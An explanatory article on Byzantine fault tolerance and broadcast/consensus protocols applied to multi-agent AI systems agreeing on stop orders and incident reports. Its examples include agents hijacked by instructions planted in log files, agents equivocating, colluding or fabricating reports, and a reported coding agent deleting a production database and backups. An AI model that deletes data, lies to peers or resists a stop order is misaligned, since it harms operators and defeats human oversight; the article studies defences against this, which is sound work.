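# Fault-Tolerant Agreement on Shutdown Signals and Incident Reports in Multi-Agent AI Systems

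## Faulty agents, delayed messages and what agreement means

Fault-tolerant agreement is a topic in distributed computing. It concerns how a group of machines that communicate by exchanging messages can all settle on the same fact or the same order, even though some may have stopped and others may be sending false messages. Much of the theory goes back to work around 1980 on computers for controlling aircraft, and databases and cloud platforms now depend on it. AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools with little supervision, face the same problem when several of them look after one system and must act together on an order to stop or a report that one of them is misbehaving.

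Suppose seven agents run a company's cloud systems. Agent 1 coordinates the others and passes on the human operator's orders. Agent 2 makes the backups, Agent 3 watches the logs, Agent 4 manages access credentials, Agent 5 restarts services that have stopped responding, Agent 6 manages storage and Agent 7 installs new software. Up to two may be faulty, and nobody knows which. Agent 3 then reports that Agent 6 is deleting backups. A stop order follows, requiring every agent to halt and leave everything as it is until a person has looked at it.

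Suppose Agents 2, 3 and 4 accept the order and the others do not. Agent 2 stops making backups, but Agent 6 keeps deleting them. Agent 4, which could have withdrawn Agent 6's credentials, has also halted. Agent 5 gets no response from the three halted agents, treats them as crashed and restarts them. The company would have been better off if all seven agents had obeyed, and probably also if all seven had carried on.

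Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes a real deletion of this kind. A coding agent destroyed the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider, and the newest usable copy was three months old. The account rests mainly on a public post by the firm's founder, Jer Crane, and it involves only one agent, so disagreement between agents played no part. But at that speed, a group that starts to deliberate once a deletion is under way has very likely started too late.

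### Crashed agents and lying agents

From here on, n is the number of agents in the group, and f is the largest number of faulty agents that a protocol can tolerate. In the example, n = 7 and f = 2. An agent here means the AI system together with the ordinary program that sends and receives its messages.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, rank faults by how destructive they are. The mildest is the crash fault, in which an agent follows the protocol until it stops for good. An example is a process that hangs forever waiting for a tool to return. Somewhat worse is the omission fault, in which the agent still follows the protocol but some of the messages it sends or should receive are lost, as when a full queue drops every tenth one.

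The most general kind of fault is the Byzantine fault, which covers any behaviour. Agent 3 might fabricate its report and accuse Agent 6 of deletions that never took place. Or Agent 6 might follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a log file it reads. A hijacked agent can stay silent, collude with another hijacked agent, or tell Agent 2 that the stop order stands and Agent 7 that the operator has cancelled it. Sending different versions of the same message to different recipients is called equivocation, and it causes most of the difficulty in this field. Because a Byzantine agent can also simply stop, a protocol that withstands f Byzantine agents withstands f crashed ones as well.

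An agent counts as correct if it follows the protocol, even if what it reports is false. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints an explanation from Crane's post in which the PocketOS agent says it guessed that its command would affect only a test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but suppose this one is right. If the agent had then sent six other agents the identical message that it had removed a test volume, it would have followed the protocol, but the message would have been false. Several correct agents can also be wrong together, which a later section discusses.

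### How long a message may take

When Agent 4 has sent nothing for a minute, it may have crashed, or its message may still be on the way. Whether the others can ever tell depends on what they may assume about delays. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, sets out the three standard assumptions:

- In the synchronous model every message arrives within a known time limit, usually written Δ.
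- In the asynchronous model every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes.
- In the partially synchronous model, which comes from Dwork and colleagues, the limit Δ holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilisation time or GST. A message sent at time t arrives by max(t, GST) + Δ. No signal tells the agents that GST has come.

The synchronous model needs a limit on message delay, Δ, and both long and short limits cause problems. With a limit of ten minutes, the group may have to wait ten minutes for a crashed agent before it can act, and backups disappear much faster than that. With a limit of a tenth of a second, some messages from honest agents will arrive late, and a protocol whose correctness depends on the limit can then produce two different decisions. Even with a well-chosen limit, the stop order may reach Agent 2 just before the deadline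 and Agent 7 just after it.

Language models make the time limit Δ harder to choose. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, note that the limit has to cover both the time a machine takes to generate a message and the time the network takes to carry it. Generation time is tiny and predictable for a circuit in an aircraft, but it is neither tiny nor predictable for an agent halfway through a long chain of tool calls. Declaring every late agent faulty does not solve the problem, because the guarantees protect only agents that do not count as faulty. Dwork and colleagues observe that if Δ is too small, all the agents may soon count as faulty.

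Partial synchrony is the usual compromise because it describes a network that works well most of the time but has bad spells. In practice, the limit doesn't have to hold forever after GST, only long enough for the protocol to finish. Abraham, Efron and colleagues (2025) point out in *Partial Synchrony variants* that many modern systems assume messages sent before GST are late but not lost, whereas the 1988 definition allows them to be lost. Under the older definition, a coordinator that sends its stop order only once, during an outage, may reach nobody, so it has to keep repeating the order.

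All three models apply the same timing assumption to every link in the network. Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues (2024) consider this too coarse, and in *Granular Synchrony* they describe a network as a mixture of synchronous, partially synchronous and asynchronous links. A system with five agents in one data centre and two behind another company's servers would fit that description better than any of the three standard models.

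### What the agents have to achieve

The word "agreement" covers two different tasks. In broadcast, one agent has something to tell the rest: Agent 1 has a stop order, or Agent 3 has a report. In consensus, every agent starts with an input of its own, say "I found deletions in the logs" or "I found none", and the group has to decide on one value. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give three requirements for consensus:

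- Agreement: no two correct agents decide on different values.
- Validity: if all correct agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- Termination: every correct agent eventually decides.

For broadcast the validity condition changes. If the sender is correct, every correct agent must end up with the value that it sent.

Validity excludes useless protocols, such as one in which seven agents always decide "carry on", whatever has happened. Those agents would agree perfectly and terminate at once. But validity still allows the group to decide either way if Agents 1, 2 and 3 have found deletions and the correct Agents 4 and 5 have not. In a broadcast, validity applies only when the sender is correct. If Agent 3 made up its report, the protocol has succeeded once every correct agent holds the same made-up report. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about a broken sensor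 in a computer. Their method makes all processors use the same reading, but the reading may still be meaningless. A successful run also doesn't have to reveal who is faulty. The agents can end up with identical records of what Agent 3 and Agent 6 each claimed without knowing which of the two to believe.

Ordinary agreement also doesn't cover agents that fail after they have decided. Suppose Agent 4 decides that the group has voted to revoke Agent 6's credentials, revokes them, and then crashes. Ordinary agreement requires only the correct agents to decide the same value, so the others may still decide differently even though the credentials are gone. Nayak and Abraham call the stricter version, which also covers agents that decide and then crash, uniform agreement. A Byzantine agent can claim any decision it likes, so the corresponding notion for Byzantine faults is provable agreement. The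 protocol produces a decision certificate, a bundle of signed messages that anyone can check later, and no attacker can produce valid certificates for two different values. A human investigator who was not connected at the time would need something like this certificate.

Engineers divide such requirements into safety and liveness. Safety means that the agents never make a wrong decision, and here it includes agreement and validity. Liveness means that they eventually make a decision. Protocols for partial synchrony normally guarantee safety at all times but liveness only after GST. This is an easy choice for a bank ledger, because a late payment does less harm than two contradictory balances, but delaying a stop order can itself cause the damage.

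### Knowing the sender and proving it to others

Agent 2 receives a message over its connection to Agent 6: "Agent 1 told me that the stop order is cancelled." If the connection is an authenticated channel, Agent 2 can be sure that Agent 6 sent the message, but it still has no reliable information about what Agent 1 said. Lamport and colleagues call such messages "oral".

A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the author can produce and anyone can check. If Agent 1 signs its orders, Agent 6 can forward or withhold an order, but it cannot alter one or forge a new one in Agent 1's name without detection. This greatly limits how a faulty agent can deceive the others, but some deception remains possible. A faulty Agent 1 can sign two contradictory orders, and two faulty agents can share their keys and sign for each other. An agent compromised by planted instructions still has its own key,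 so its false reports will carry valid signatures.

Signed messages also need serial numbers. Anyone who has seen a signed message can copy it, so Lamport and colleagues number the messages to make each one unique. Otherwise Agent 6 could save a genuine "resume work" order from last week and resend it tonight.

### Why three agents fail and four succeed

Three agents are not always enough to cope with one that lies, though for a long time they seemed to be, since two honest machines can outvote one. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit that they had "naively assumed" simple majority voting would do when they were designing SIFT, an aircraft control computer.

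A coordinator and two other agents, B and C, exchange unsigned messages. The coordinator sends B and C an order, "stop" or "continue", and they tell each other what they received.

In one possible situation, the coordinator is correct and sends "stop" to both B and C, but C is faulty and tells B that it was told to continue. Validity requires B to stop because the coordinator is correct.

In another situation, the coordinator is faulty. It sends "stop" to B and "continue" to C, and C truthfully tells B that it was told to continue. B has received the same messages as before, so it cannot tell the two situations apart and must again stop. C must continue by the same reasoning, because the coordinator told it to continue and it cannot rule out that B is lying. B therefore stops while C continues, so they fail to agree.

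Exchanging more messages does not make agreement possible. The proof in the 1980 paper holds even if the agents exchange messages for an unlimited number of rounds. Lamport and colleagues refer to that proof and warn that informal arguments about these protocols have often turned out to be wrong.

With a fourth agent, D, the method works. The coordinator sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then holds three values and takes the majority. If the coordinator is correct and orders "stop" but D lies, B and C each hold "stop" from the coordinator and from each other, so both stop. If the coordinator lies, B, C and D are all correct and relay truthfully, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result, whatever the coordinator sent. They need a default for when an order never arrives or no value has a majority, and for a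 group like this one the default could well be "stop".

Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to withstand f Byzantine ones. Lamport and colleagues show this by reducing the general case to the case of three agents, one of them Byzantine. Suppose a protocol let six agents withstand two Byzantine ones. Then three machines could run it, each playing the part of two agents. One faulty machine would produce only two faulty agents, which the protocol can withstand, so three machines could withstand one faulty machine. Since that is impossible, six agents are too few for f = 2. Seven are enough, which is why the example has seven. Withstanding more Byzantine agents also takes more relaying. The method of Pease and colleagues needs f + 1 rounds of messages, or three rounds for f = 2.

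Lamport and colleagues show that a weaker requirement, for instance that all correct agents schedule their halt within ten minutes of one another, does not reduce the number of agents needed. Suppose three agents, one of which may be faulty, could reach this approximate agreement. A coordinator could then send "1:00" to mean stop and "2:00" to mean continue. An agent that ended up with a time close to either one would know what to do, and an agent with a time in between would ask its neighbour. The three would thus reach exact agreement, which is impossible.

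### Quorums

In most practical protocols, an agent collects votes and acts once it has enough of them. The number of votes it needs is called a quorum, and two conditions determine its size.

Up to f of the n agents may never answer, so an agent that waits for more than n − f votes may wait forever. With n = 3f + 1, it can safely wait for at most 2f + 1 votes.

The second comes from equivocation, because faulty agents may vote both ways. Take two sets of 2f + 1 agents each, out of 3f + 1 in all. Together they have 4f + 2 places to fill, so they must overlap in at least

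(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

agents. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one agent in the overlap is correct. A correct agent does not vote for two contradictory values in the same vote. It follows that two contradictory values cannot both gather a quorum.

The quorum for the seven agents is five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and at most two of those are faulty.

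A bare majority of four can produce two conflicting results. Suppose Agents 6 and 7 are faulty and the five correct agents are divided, two for stopping and three for carrying on. Agents 6 and 7 send a "stop" vote to some colleagues and a "carry on" vote to others. "Stop" then has a majority with four votes and "carry on" has one with five, so different agents may act on different results. With a quorum of five, "stop" falls short. The two sides cannot both reach five, because each would need three correct voters besides the two faulty agents, and there are only five correct voters. A quorum of six would also prevent conflicting results, but two silent agents could then block every decision. Five is the only size that satisfies both conditions when n = 7 and f = 2.

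If the designers could rule out lying and had to handle only crashes, a majority would be a large enough quorum, because any two majorities share at least one agent, and that agent votes honestly. Seven agents could then tolerate three crashes with a quorum of four.

### How many faults each setting allows

The next table gives the largest number of Byzantine agents that a group of n can withstand, with the figure for n = 7 in brackets. Reliable broadcast suits networks without a firm time limit on message delivery. It replaces termination with the weaker requirement that if one correct agent accepts a message, all correct agents eventually accept it. If the sender is faulty, it is possible that no agent accepts anything.

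| Timing | Task | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Broadcast | f < n/3 (2) | any number |
| Synchronous | Consensus | f < n/3 (2) | f < n/2 (3) |
| Partially synchronous or asynchronous | Reliable broadcast | f < n/3 (2) | f < n/3 (2) |
| Partially synchronous | Consensus | f < n/3 (2) | f < n/3 (2) |
| Asynchronous | Consensus | f < n/3 (2), randomised protocols only | f < n/3 (2), randomised protocols only |

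The restriction to randomised protocols comes from a 1985 theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash, every consensus protocol has a possible run that never ends. Randomised protocols still have such runs, but these can be so unlikely that the expected number of rounds is a small constant.

Signatures help most in a synchronous broadcast. In the earlier example with the coordinator, B and C, if the coordinator sends a signed "stop" to B and a signed "continue" to C, then B and C show each other the orders they received. Both now hold two contradictory orders signed by the coordinator, so both can detect that it is faulty, and both fall back on the default.

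Consensus gains less from signatures than broadcast does. Suppose three of six agents report deletions, the other three report none, and up to half of the agents may be faulty. Each group must allow for the possibility that the other three are all lying, so validity requires each group to decide on its own value, and the two groups disagree. Signatures cannot resolve this, because every report is authentic. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) gives a second reason, about certificates. In Dolev–Strong, the best-known signed broadcast protocol, an agent accepts a message only if it arrives in the right round, but someone who examines the signatures later cannot check when they arrived. Decisions that outsiders can verify need f < n/2.

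This distinction seems to explain why summaries of the signed case differ. Dwork and colleagues list a synchronous system with signatures as able to tolerate any number of faults, but the protocol they rely on assumes that a designated sender has signed the starting value, which makes the task a broadcast. Microsoft's web page about the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as enough with signatures, although the paper proves the stronger result for broadcast.

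Once the time limit on message delivery becomes unreliable, signatures no longer raise the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate. Suppose six agents are split into three pairs, the third pair is faulty, and the network delays all messages between the first pair and the second. The faulty agents sign messages in favour of stopping for the first pair, and messages in favour of carrying on for the second. The first pair has now heard from four of the six agents, counting itself, and all four favour stopping. It cannot wait for the other two, which may have crashed for good, so it stops. The second pair carries on for the same reason. The two pairs discover that the faulty agents signed contradictory messages only when the delayed messages arrive, after both pairs have acted.

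The higher figures in the signed column therefore apply only while the delay bound Δ holds. A company that cannot guarantee its agents will answer within Δ should assume that a group of seven tolerates at most two faulty agents, with or without signatures.

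## Broadcast: getting one message to every correct agent

Suppose Agent 1 sends a stop order to the other six agents one after another and crashes after the third message. Agents 2, 3 and 4 have the order, but no remaining agent is due to send it to Agents 5, 6 and 7. If agents can fail only by crashing, the remedy is for every agent to send the order to all the others when it first receives it, before acting on it. If any agent acts on the order, it has already sent it to all the others, so every agent that keeps running will receive the order as long as the network loses no messages, however many agents crash.

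With 1,000 agents, this takes almost a million messages per order. It also doesn't stop a sender from giving different orders to different agents. Gossip cuts the number of messages, but a lying sender can still divide the group. The protocols described after gossip are designed to prevent this.

### Gossip

In each round of a gossip protocol, every agent that has the message sends a copy to one other agent chosen at random. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, by Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), credits the first analysis to Frieze and Grimmett, who showed that the message very probably reaches all n agents in about log₂ n + ln n rounds.

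The two terms correspond to two phases. In the first, almost every copy goes to an agent that doesn't have one yet, so the number of informed agents doubles each round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. For 1,000 agents, log₂ n is about 10, and after roughly that many rounds a large part of the group has the message. In the second phase, nearly everyone is informed and almost 1,000 copies go to random recipients each round. An uninformed agent has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of receiving none of them. The number of uninformed agents therefore falls to about 37% of its previous value each round, and reducing it from 1,000 to below one takes ln 1,000 rounds, or about 6.9, which brings the total to about 16.9 rounds.

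Anyone planning a stop order also needs to know how much the number of rounds varies. Daknama and colleagues find that the average is about 1.18 rounds above the formula, or about 18 rounds for 1,000 agents. Applied to 1,000 agents, their limiting distribution gives a chance of about 37% that everyone has the message after 17 rounds, 95% after 20 and 99.9% after 24.

Crashed agents slow gossip down very little. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) attributes this robustness to the random choice of recipients, since no agent depends on one specific agent for its copy. If a tenth of the 1,000 agents have crashed, about a tenth of the copies are sent to crashed agents, and by a rough calculation the message needs one or two extra rounds.

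A lying sender can divide the group. Suppose a faulty coordinator tells one agent "stop" and another "continue", and each agent acts on the first version it receives. Both versions spread at the same speed, and after 20 rounds every agent has an order, but some have "stop" and others have "continue". Signatures don't prevent this, because the coordinator can sign both versions. An agent that later receives the other version can prove that the coordinator lied, but by then it may have acted. In *Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) describe a signed gossip protocol called Murmur that has this weakness. With high probability, if one correct agent receives a message then they all receive one, but a Byzantine sender can make them receive different ones.

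### The proposal to use gossip among AI agents

Two preprints from 2025 propose gossip for groups of AI agents. The earlier one, *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025), starts from the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets one agent hand a task to another. Neither standard has a built-in way to elect a leader, reach consensus or recover from a failed agent. Habiba and Khan suggest adding a gossip layer, but they concede that gossip spreads false or malicious data as readily as true data, and they call a secure version an open research problem.

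In *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose a gossip architecture in which agents continually exchange what they know with random peers, in a layer beneath their ordinary directed messages. A filter passes on safety-critical information aggressively and holds back routine updates. They claim that information reaches thousands of agents in a time that grows only logarithmically with their number, that no agent is a single point of failure, and that agents can divide up work and detect failed agents without a central controller.

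Khan and colleagues do not test these claims. Their introduction mentions benchmark results, but the experiments section describes two planned simulations, a factory with five agents and a disaster zone with ten, and states that it reports no empirical results. They also acknowledge that their design assumes honest, cooperative agents and offers no formal guarantee of consistency under attack. They list real-time control in safety-critical settings among the uses for which gossip is unsuitable. This seems to rule out relying on gossip alone for a stop order, although it could still give early warning with little overhead.

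One of their suggested protections is that an agent should act on news only after several independent peers have confirmed it. This would help against a single agent inventing a hazard. Whether it helps against an equivocating sender depends on how many confirmations are required. If three are enough in a group of 1,000, agents that heard "stop" and agents that heard "continue" can each easily find three peers that heard the same message. The peers are also not independent if they are all repeating the same sender. The required number of confirmations has to be a quorum, meaning one large enough that two contradictory messages cannot both reach it.

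### Collecting signed echoes

Echo broadcast uses quorums and signatures to prevent contradictory messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) traces it to a 1994 protocol by Reiter. With a final step that hands out the result, it works as follows:

1. The sender signs its message and sends it to all agents.
2. Each agent checks the first message it receives from the sender. If the message passes the check, the agent signs it too and returns it. This reply is the echo, and an agent gives only one per broadcast.
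3. When the sender has echoes from n − f agents, counting its own, it combines them into a certificate and sends that to everyone.
4. An agent accepts a message when it receives a valid certificate for it.

A certificate needs signatures from a quorum, which is five of the seven agents. Any two quorums share a correct agent, and correct agents echo only once, so contradictory certificates cannot exist. This holds for any f below n/3, with no assumption about message delays. A correct sender always gets its certificate, because it needs replies only from the n − f agents that are certain to answer.

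The check in step 2 can cover more than the sender's signature. The designers can supply any yes-or-no test, such as whether a stop order also carries the human operator's signature. At least three of the five signers are correct, so an order that fails the test can never obtain a certificate. With the operator-signature test, a hijacked Agent 1 could still delay or withhold the operator's orders, but it could not forge one.

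A faulty sender can still cause only some of the correct agents to accept a message. Suppose Agents 1 and 6 are faulty, and Agent 1 sends "stop" to Agents 2, 3 and 4 and "continue" to Agents 5 and 7. "Stop" collects echoes from three correct agents and both faulty ones, which makes five, while "continue" can collect at most four. Agent 1 now holds a valid certificate for "stop" and shows it only to Agent 2. Agent 2 stops, while Agents 3, 4, 5 and 7 keep running and waiting for a certificate. The protocol's guarantee still holds, because no two correct agents have accepted different messages. The certificate proves only that at least n − 2f correct agents, here three, have seen the message, and those agents may not know that the certificate exists.

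Agent 2 can fix this by forwarding the certificate to every agent before it acts. The certificate is valid no matter who delivers it, so every correct agent will then accept "stop" too. With this addition, echo broadcast becomes reliable broadcast, in which either all correct agents accept the same message or none accepts any. Stop orders need particular care, because an agent that halts as soon as it accepts one never forwards the certificate. The ordinary program that handles the agent's messages has to finish sending, and resend whatever the network loses, even after the language model has stopped work.

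### Bracha's reliable broadcast

Gabriel Bracha's protocol, first published in 1984, achieves reliable broadcast without signatures. The agents need only authenticated channels. Since an agent cannot prove to others what it has received, a certificate is impossible. A second round of messages, in which the agents tell each other that they are ready to accept, takes its place. Decentralized Thoughts (2020) gives the rules, which apply whenever f is below n/3:

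- SEND: the sender sends its message to all agents.
- ECHO: when an agent receives the first SEND from the sender, it sends an ECHO with that message to all agents. It sends only one ECHO.
- READY: an agent sends a READY for a message to all agents once it has ECHOs for that message from n − f agents, or READYs for it from f + 1 agents. It sends only one READY.
- Acceptance: an agent accepts a message once it has READYs for it from n − f agents.

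Each agent counts its own messages toward the thresholds. In a group of four with f = 1, an agent needs three ECHOs or two READYs before it sends its READY, and three READYs before it accepts. In the group of seven, with f = 2, it needs five ECHOs or three READYs to send its READY, and five READYs to accept.

#### A sender that tells C something different

In one example, a group of four has a faulty sender S and three correct agents, A, B and C. S sends "stop" to A and B and "continue" to C. A and B each send an ECHO for "stop" to everyone, and C sends everyone an ECHO for "continue". S then sends an ECHO for "stop" to A and B only, in an attempt to make them stop while C continues.

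| Agent | SEND from S | ECHOs for "stop" | ECHOs for "continue" | First READYs for "stop" | Final READYs for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "stop" | A, B, S | C | A, B | A, B, C |
| B | "stop" | A, B, S | C | A, B | A, B, C |
| C | "continue" | A, B | C | A, B | A, B, C |

A and B each have three ECHOs for "stop", which is enough for both to send a READY for "stop" to everyone. C has only two and can't send a READY on that basis. "Continue" has one ECHO and would have only two even if S added its own.

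Then C receives the READYs from A and B. Two is f + 1, so C also sends a READY for "stop", even though the sender told it to continue and it has already sent an ECHO for "continue". All three correct agents now hold three READYs for "stop", from A, B and C, and accept it without needing one from S.

Without the f + 1 rule, the same faulty sender could have split the group. A and B would each have sent a READY, but C would not have. S could then have sent its own READY to A alone. A would have had three READYs and stopped, while B and C would have had only two and waited forever.

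If agents skip READY to save a step and accept after n − f ECHOs, one correct agent can accept a message that the others never accept. Decentralized Thoughts presents a version of this shortcut as an exercise, in which an agent that has not yet sent an ECHO may also send one after seeing f + 1 ECHOs from others. Readers must prove the shortcut correct or find a counterexample, and the case of A, B and C is one. If S sends its ECHO for "stop" only to A, A has three and accepts. B and C have two each, and C can't send an ECHO for "stop" because it has already used its only ECHO on "continue". In Bracha's protocol, C can still send a READY after using its ECHO.

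#### Why the thresholds work in general

The ECHO threshold stops correct agents from sending READYs for different messages. Suppose some correct agents sent READY for "stop" and others for "continue". The first correct agent to send each READY can't have acted on f + 1 matching READYs, because at least one of those would have come from an earlier correct agent. Each must therefore have received n − f ECHOs for its message. Any two sets of n − f agents share a correct agent, which would have had to send two different ECHOs, but a correct agent sends only one.

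Suppose one correct agent has accepted "stop". It has received n − f READYs, and at least f + 1 of them come from correct agents, which sent the same READY to everyone. Every other correct agent will eventually receive those f + 1 READYs and send its own. Since there are at least n − f correct agents, every correct agent will eventually receive enough READYs to accept "stop".

By the same argument, if every message arrives within Δ, the last correct agent accepts at most 2Δ after the first, even when the sender is faulty. The f + 1 READYs reach everyone within Δ of the first acceptance, and the READYs they trigger arrive within another Δ. With a correct sender, the whole broadcast takes three message delays, one each for SEND, ECHO and READY.

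If there is even one more faulty agent than the protocol is designed to tolerate, correct agents can accept different messages. Suppose a group of four is designed to tolerate one faulty agent, but both S and C are faulty. S sends "stop" to A and "continue" to B. Both faulty agents then send ECHOs and READYs for "stop" to A and for "continue" to B. A counts three ECHOs and three READYs for "stop", including its own, and accepts it. B does the same for "continue". Before accepting, neither agent receives any sign that the assumption about f was wrong.

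#### Very large groups

As the group grows, each agent must hear from more agents to reach a quorum. With 1,000 agents and f = 333, every agent needs ECHOs from 667 agents, and then as many READYs. Guerraoui and colleagues replace the quorums with random samples. In their protocol Sieve, each agent asks a random sample of the group which message they received, and accepts a message only if enough of the sample report the same one. Correct agents are then very unlikely to accept different messages, but as with echo broadcast, some may accept nothing. Another protocol, Contagion, adds a step like Bracha's READY. An agent becomes ready when it finds enough ready agents in its sample, and accepts the message only when it finds a larger number.

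The number of messages each agent handles then grows with the logarithm of the group's size, but every guarantee has a small probability of failing. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that this probability can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ for systems with thousands of members. They assume that the attacker doesn't know which correct agents are sampling each other, and that the set of faulty agents is fixed from the start. For AI agents, the first assumption looks doubtful if all their messages pass through one logging service, and the second looks doubtful if an attacker can hijack them one by one with planted instructions.

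### Dolev–Strong

Three faulty agents out of seven are too many for Bracha's protocol. If agents can sign their messages and messages reliably arrive within Δ, the Dolev–Strong protocol of 1983 tolerates any number of faulty agents below n. The correct agents always reach a decision, even if the sender is faulty.

A simpler protocol that fails helps explain the idea. A Decentralized Thoughts post on Dolev–Strong (2019) begins with this protocol, which uses two rounds for f = 1. In round 1, the sender signs its order and sends it to everyone. In round 2, everyone forwards what they received. At the end, an agent that has seen exactly one order obeys it, and an agent that has seen none or several uses a default, here "stop". If the sender gives out two orders in round 1, everyone sees both in round 2 and stops.

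But a faulty sender can stay silent in round 1 and send a signed "continue" to B alone in round 2. B continues because it has seen one order, while C stops because it has seen none. No round is left for B to forward the order to C. Adding a third round doesn't help, because the sender can wait until then to send the order.

Dolev and Strong's solution is to require more signatures the later a message arrives:

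1. In round 1 the sender signs its order and sends it to all agents.
2. At the end of round k, an agent takes note of an order only if it carries k valid signatures from k different agents, beginning with the sender's. If k is below f + 1, the agent adds its own signature and sends the longer chain to everyone in round k + 1.
3. After round f + 1, an agent that has noted exactly one order accepts it. An agent that has noted none, or more than one, uses the default.

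No agent has to forward more than two different orders, because two are enough to make everyone fall back on the default.

In the two-round example, B now rejects the late "continue" because it has only the sender's signature and round 2 requires two. For the seven agents with f = 2, there are three rounds. If Agents 1 and 6 are faulty, they can produce a chain of two signatures by themselves at any time. But to get Agent 2 to note an order in round 3, they need a third signature, which must come from a correct agent, say Agent 3. Agent 3 signs an order only when it sends the chain to everyone, which it must have done by round 3 at the latest. So if Agent 2 has noted the order, all the other correct agents have too.

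This works for any f, because f + 1 signatures always include one from a correct agent. If an agent notes an order before the last round, it still has time to pass the order on. At the end, therefore, all correct agents have the same single order, all have none, or all have at least two and use the default. Even if five of the seven agents are faulty, the remaining two will agree after six rounds.

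No protocol without random choices can use fewer rounds. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, prove that f + 1 rounds are necessary whatever information the agents exchange. Each round must last long enough for the slowest permitted message to arrive. If Δ is ten seconds and f = 2, the agents wait 30 seconds before acting, even if the sender is honest and every message arrives immediately, because a contradictory order could still appear until the last round.

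The agents also need to know when round 1 begins, because an agent that has heard nothing can fall back on the default only if it knows a broadcast was due. For instance, Agent 1 could broadcast "stop" or "continue" at the start of every minute, but Agent 3 can't send an unexpected report this way unless it has a regular slot of its own. Each agent must also know every other agent's public key beforehand. Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026) study what happens when only some agents have registered a key, a question that Dolev and Strong had already raised.

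#### What happens when a message is late

Dolev–Strong can lose agreement if the delay limit fails, even if every forwarder is honest. Suppose the agents are S, B, C and D, with f = 1 and therefore two rounds, and the default is again "stop". The faulty sender S signs "continue" and sends it only to B in round 1. B signs it and forwards it to C and D in round 2. The message reaches D in time, but a network fault delays C's copy until after the deadline. B and D continue, while C defaults to "stop".

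C can't fix this by accepting the chain late. If agents accepted late chains, a faulty sender could hold back an order until every agent had decided and then release it to one of them, which is the attack the signature rule was meant to prevent. C also can't tell whether B sent the chain late or the network delayed it. Decentralized Thoughts remarks that Lamport and colleagues had suggested a very similar signed protocol, but apparently without stating that agents must reject late chains.

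The default determines how a delay affects an honest order. If the default is "stop" and a correct sender orders a stop, every correct agent stops, even one that hears nothing, because nobody can forge a signed "continue". If the sender orders them to continue, an agent that is cut off will stop unnecessarily. If the default is "continue", an agent that is cut off will miss a real stop order and keep working. So "stop" looks like the better default, although it causes some interruptions whenever the network is slow. That default doesn't protect against a faulty sender, as B and D show.

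### Endless waiting and different orders of arrival

Bracha's protocol and echo broadcast with forwarding don't rely on a delay limit for safety, but they don't guarantee that anything will be accepted if the sender is faulty. Suppose S sends "stop" to A, "continue" to B and nothing to C, and then falls silent. In Bracha's protocol, each order has one ECHO but needs three, so A, B and C will wait forever. In echo broadcast, the echoes go only to the sender, so C would not know that a broadcast had begun. An honest sender that crashes after reaching only a few agents can cause the same problem.

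A timeout doesn't solve this. If C gives up after a minute and concludes that there is no order, A and B may already have accepted "stop", and their READYs may be on their way to C. C can pause its own work as a precaution while it waits, but it cannot conclude that the others have accepted nothing. The agents need consensus to agree that a broadcast has failed.

Reliable broadcast also handles each message separately, so correct agents can accept the same messages in different orders. Suppose Agent 1 broadcasts "stop", and Agent 4, which the operator has also authorized, broadcasts "resume". Both broadcasts succeed, so every correct agent accepts both messages. Agent 2 accepts "stop" and then "resume", and goes back to work. Agent 7 accepts "resume" and then "stop", and halts.

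Serial numbers give the order of messages from a single sender, though a faulty sender can skip number 12 and leave the other agents waiting for it before they act on number 13. The numbers don't determine whether Agent 1's twelfth message comes before or after Agent 4's third. To settle that, the agents have to agree on one order for all senders' messages, which is a consensus problem.

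## Consensus: deciding on one value or one order of events

Consensus is slower and more complicated than broadcast, so it helps to know which messages need it. Suppose the seven agents keep a shared list of incident reports. Agent 3 reports that Agent 6 is deleting backups, and Agent 4 reports a series of failed logins. If both reports go out by reliable broadcast, Agent 2 and Agent 7 may receive them in different orders, but both end up with the same two reports. A third report adds to the list without changing the earlier entries, so the agents don't need consensus on the order of reports. They do need it for "stop" and "resume" because, as the previous section showed, the result depends on which command came last.

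### Which facts need an order

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein, 2019) presents the CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), which states that a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if additional input can only add to its output, so that if the input set S is contained in T, then P(S) is contained in P(T).

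Detecting deadlocks in a distributed database and collecting garbage across several machines show the difference. A deadlock is a circle of transactions, each waiting for the next. Once two machines have pooled enough information to see the circle, nothing a third machine reports can undo it, so they can announce the deadlock immediately. Garbage collection frees a running program's memory by deleting objects that nothing refers to any more. A machine that sees no reference to an object may still learn of one elsewhere, so it must hear from all the other machines before it deletes the object.

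By the same test, "at least three agents have reported deletions by Agent 6" needs no consensus because later messages cannot make it false, whereas a later objection would make "no agent objects to deleting this backup" false.

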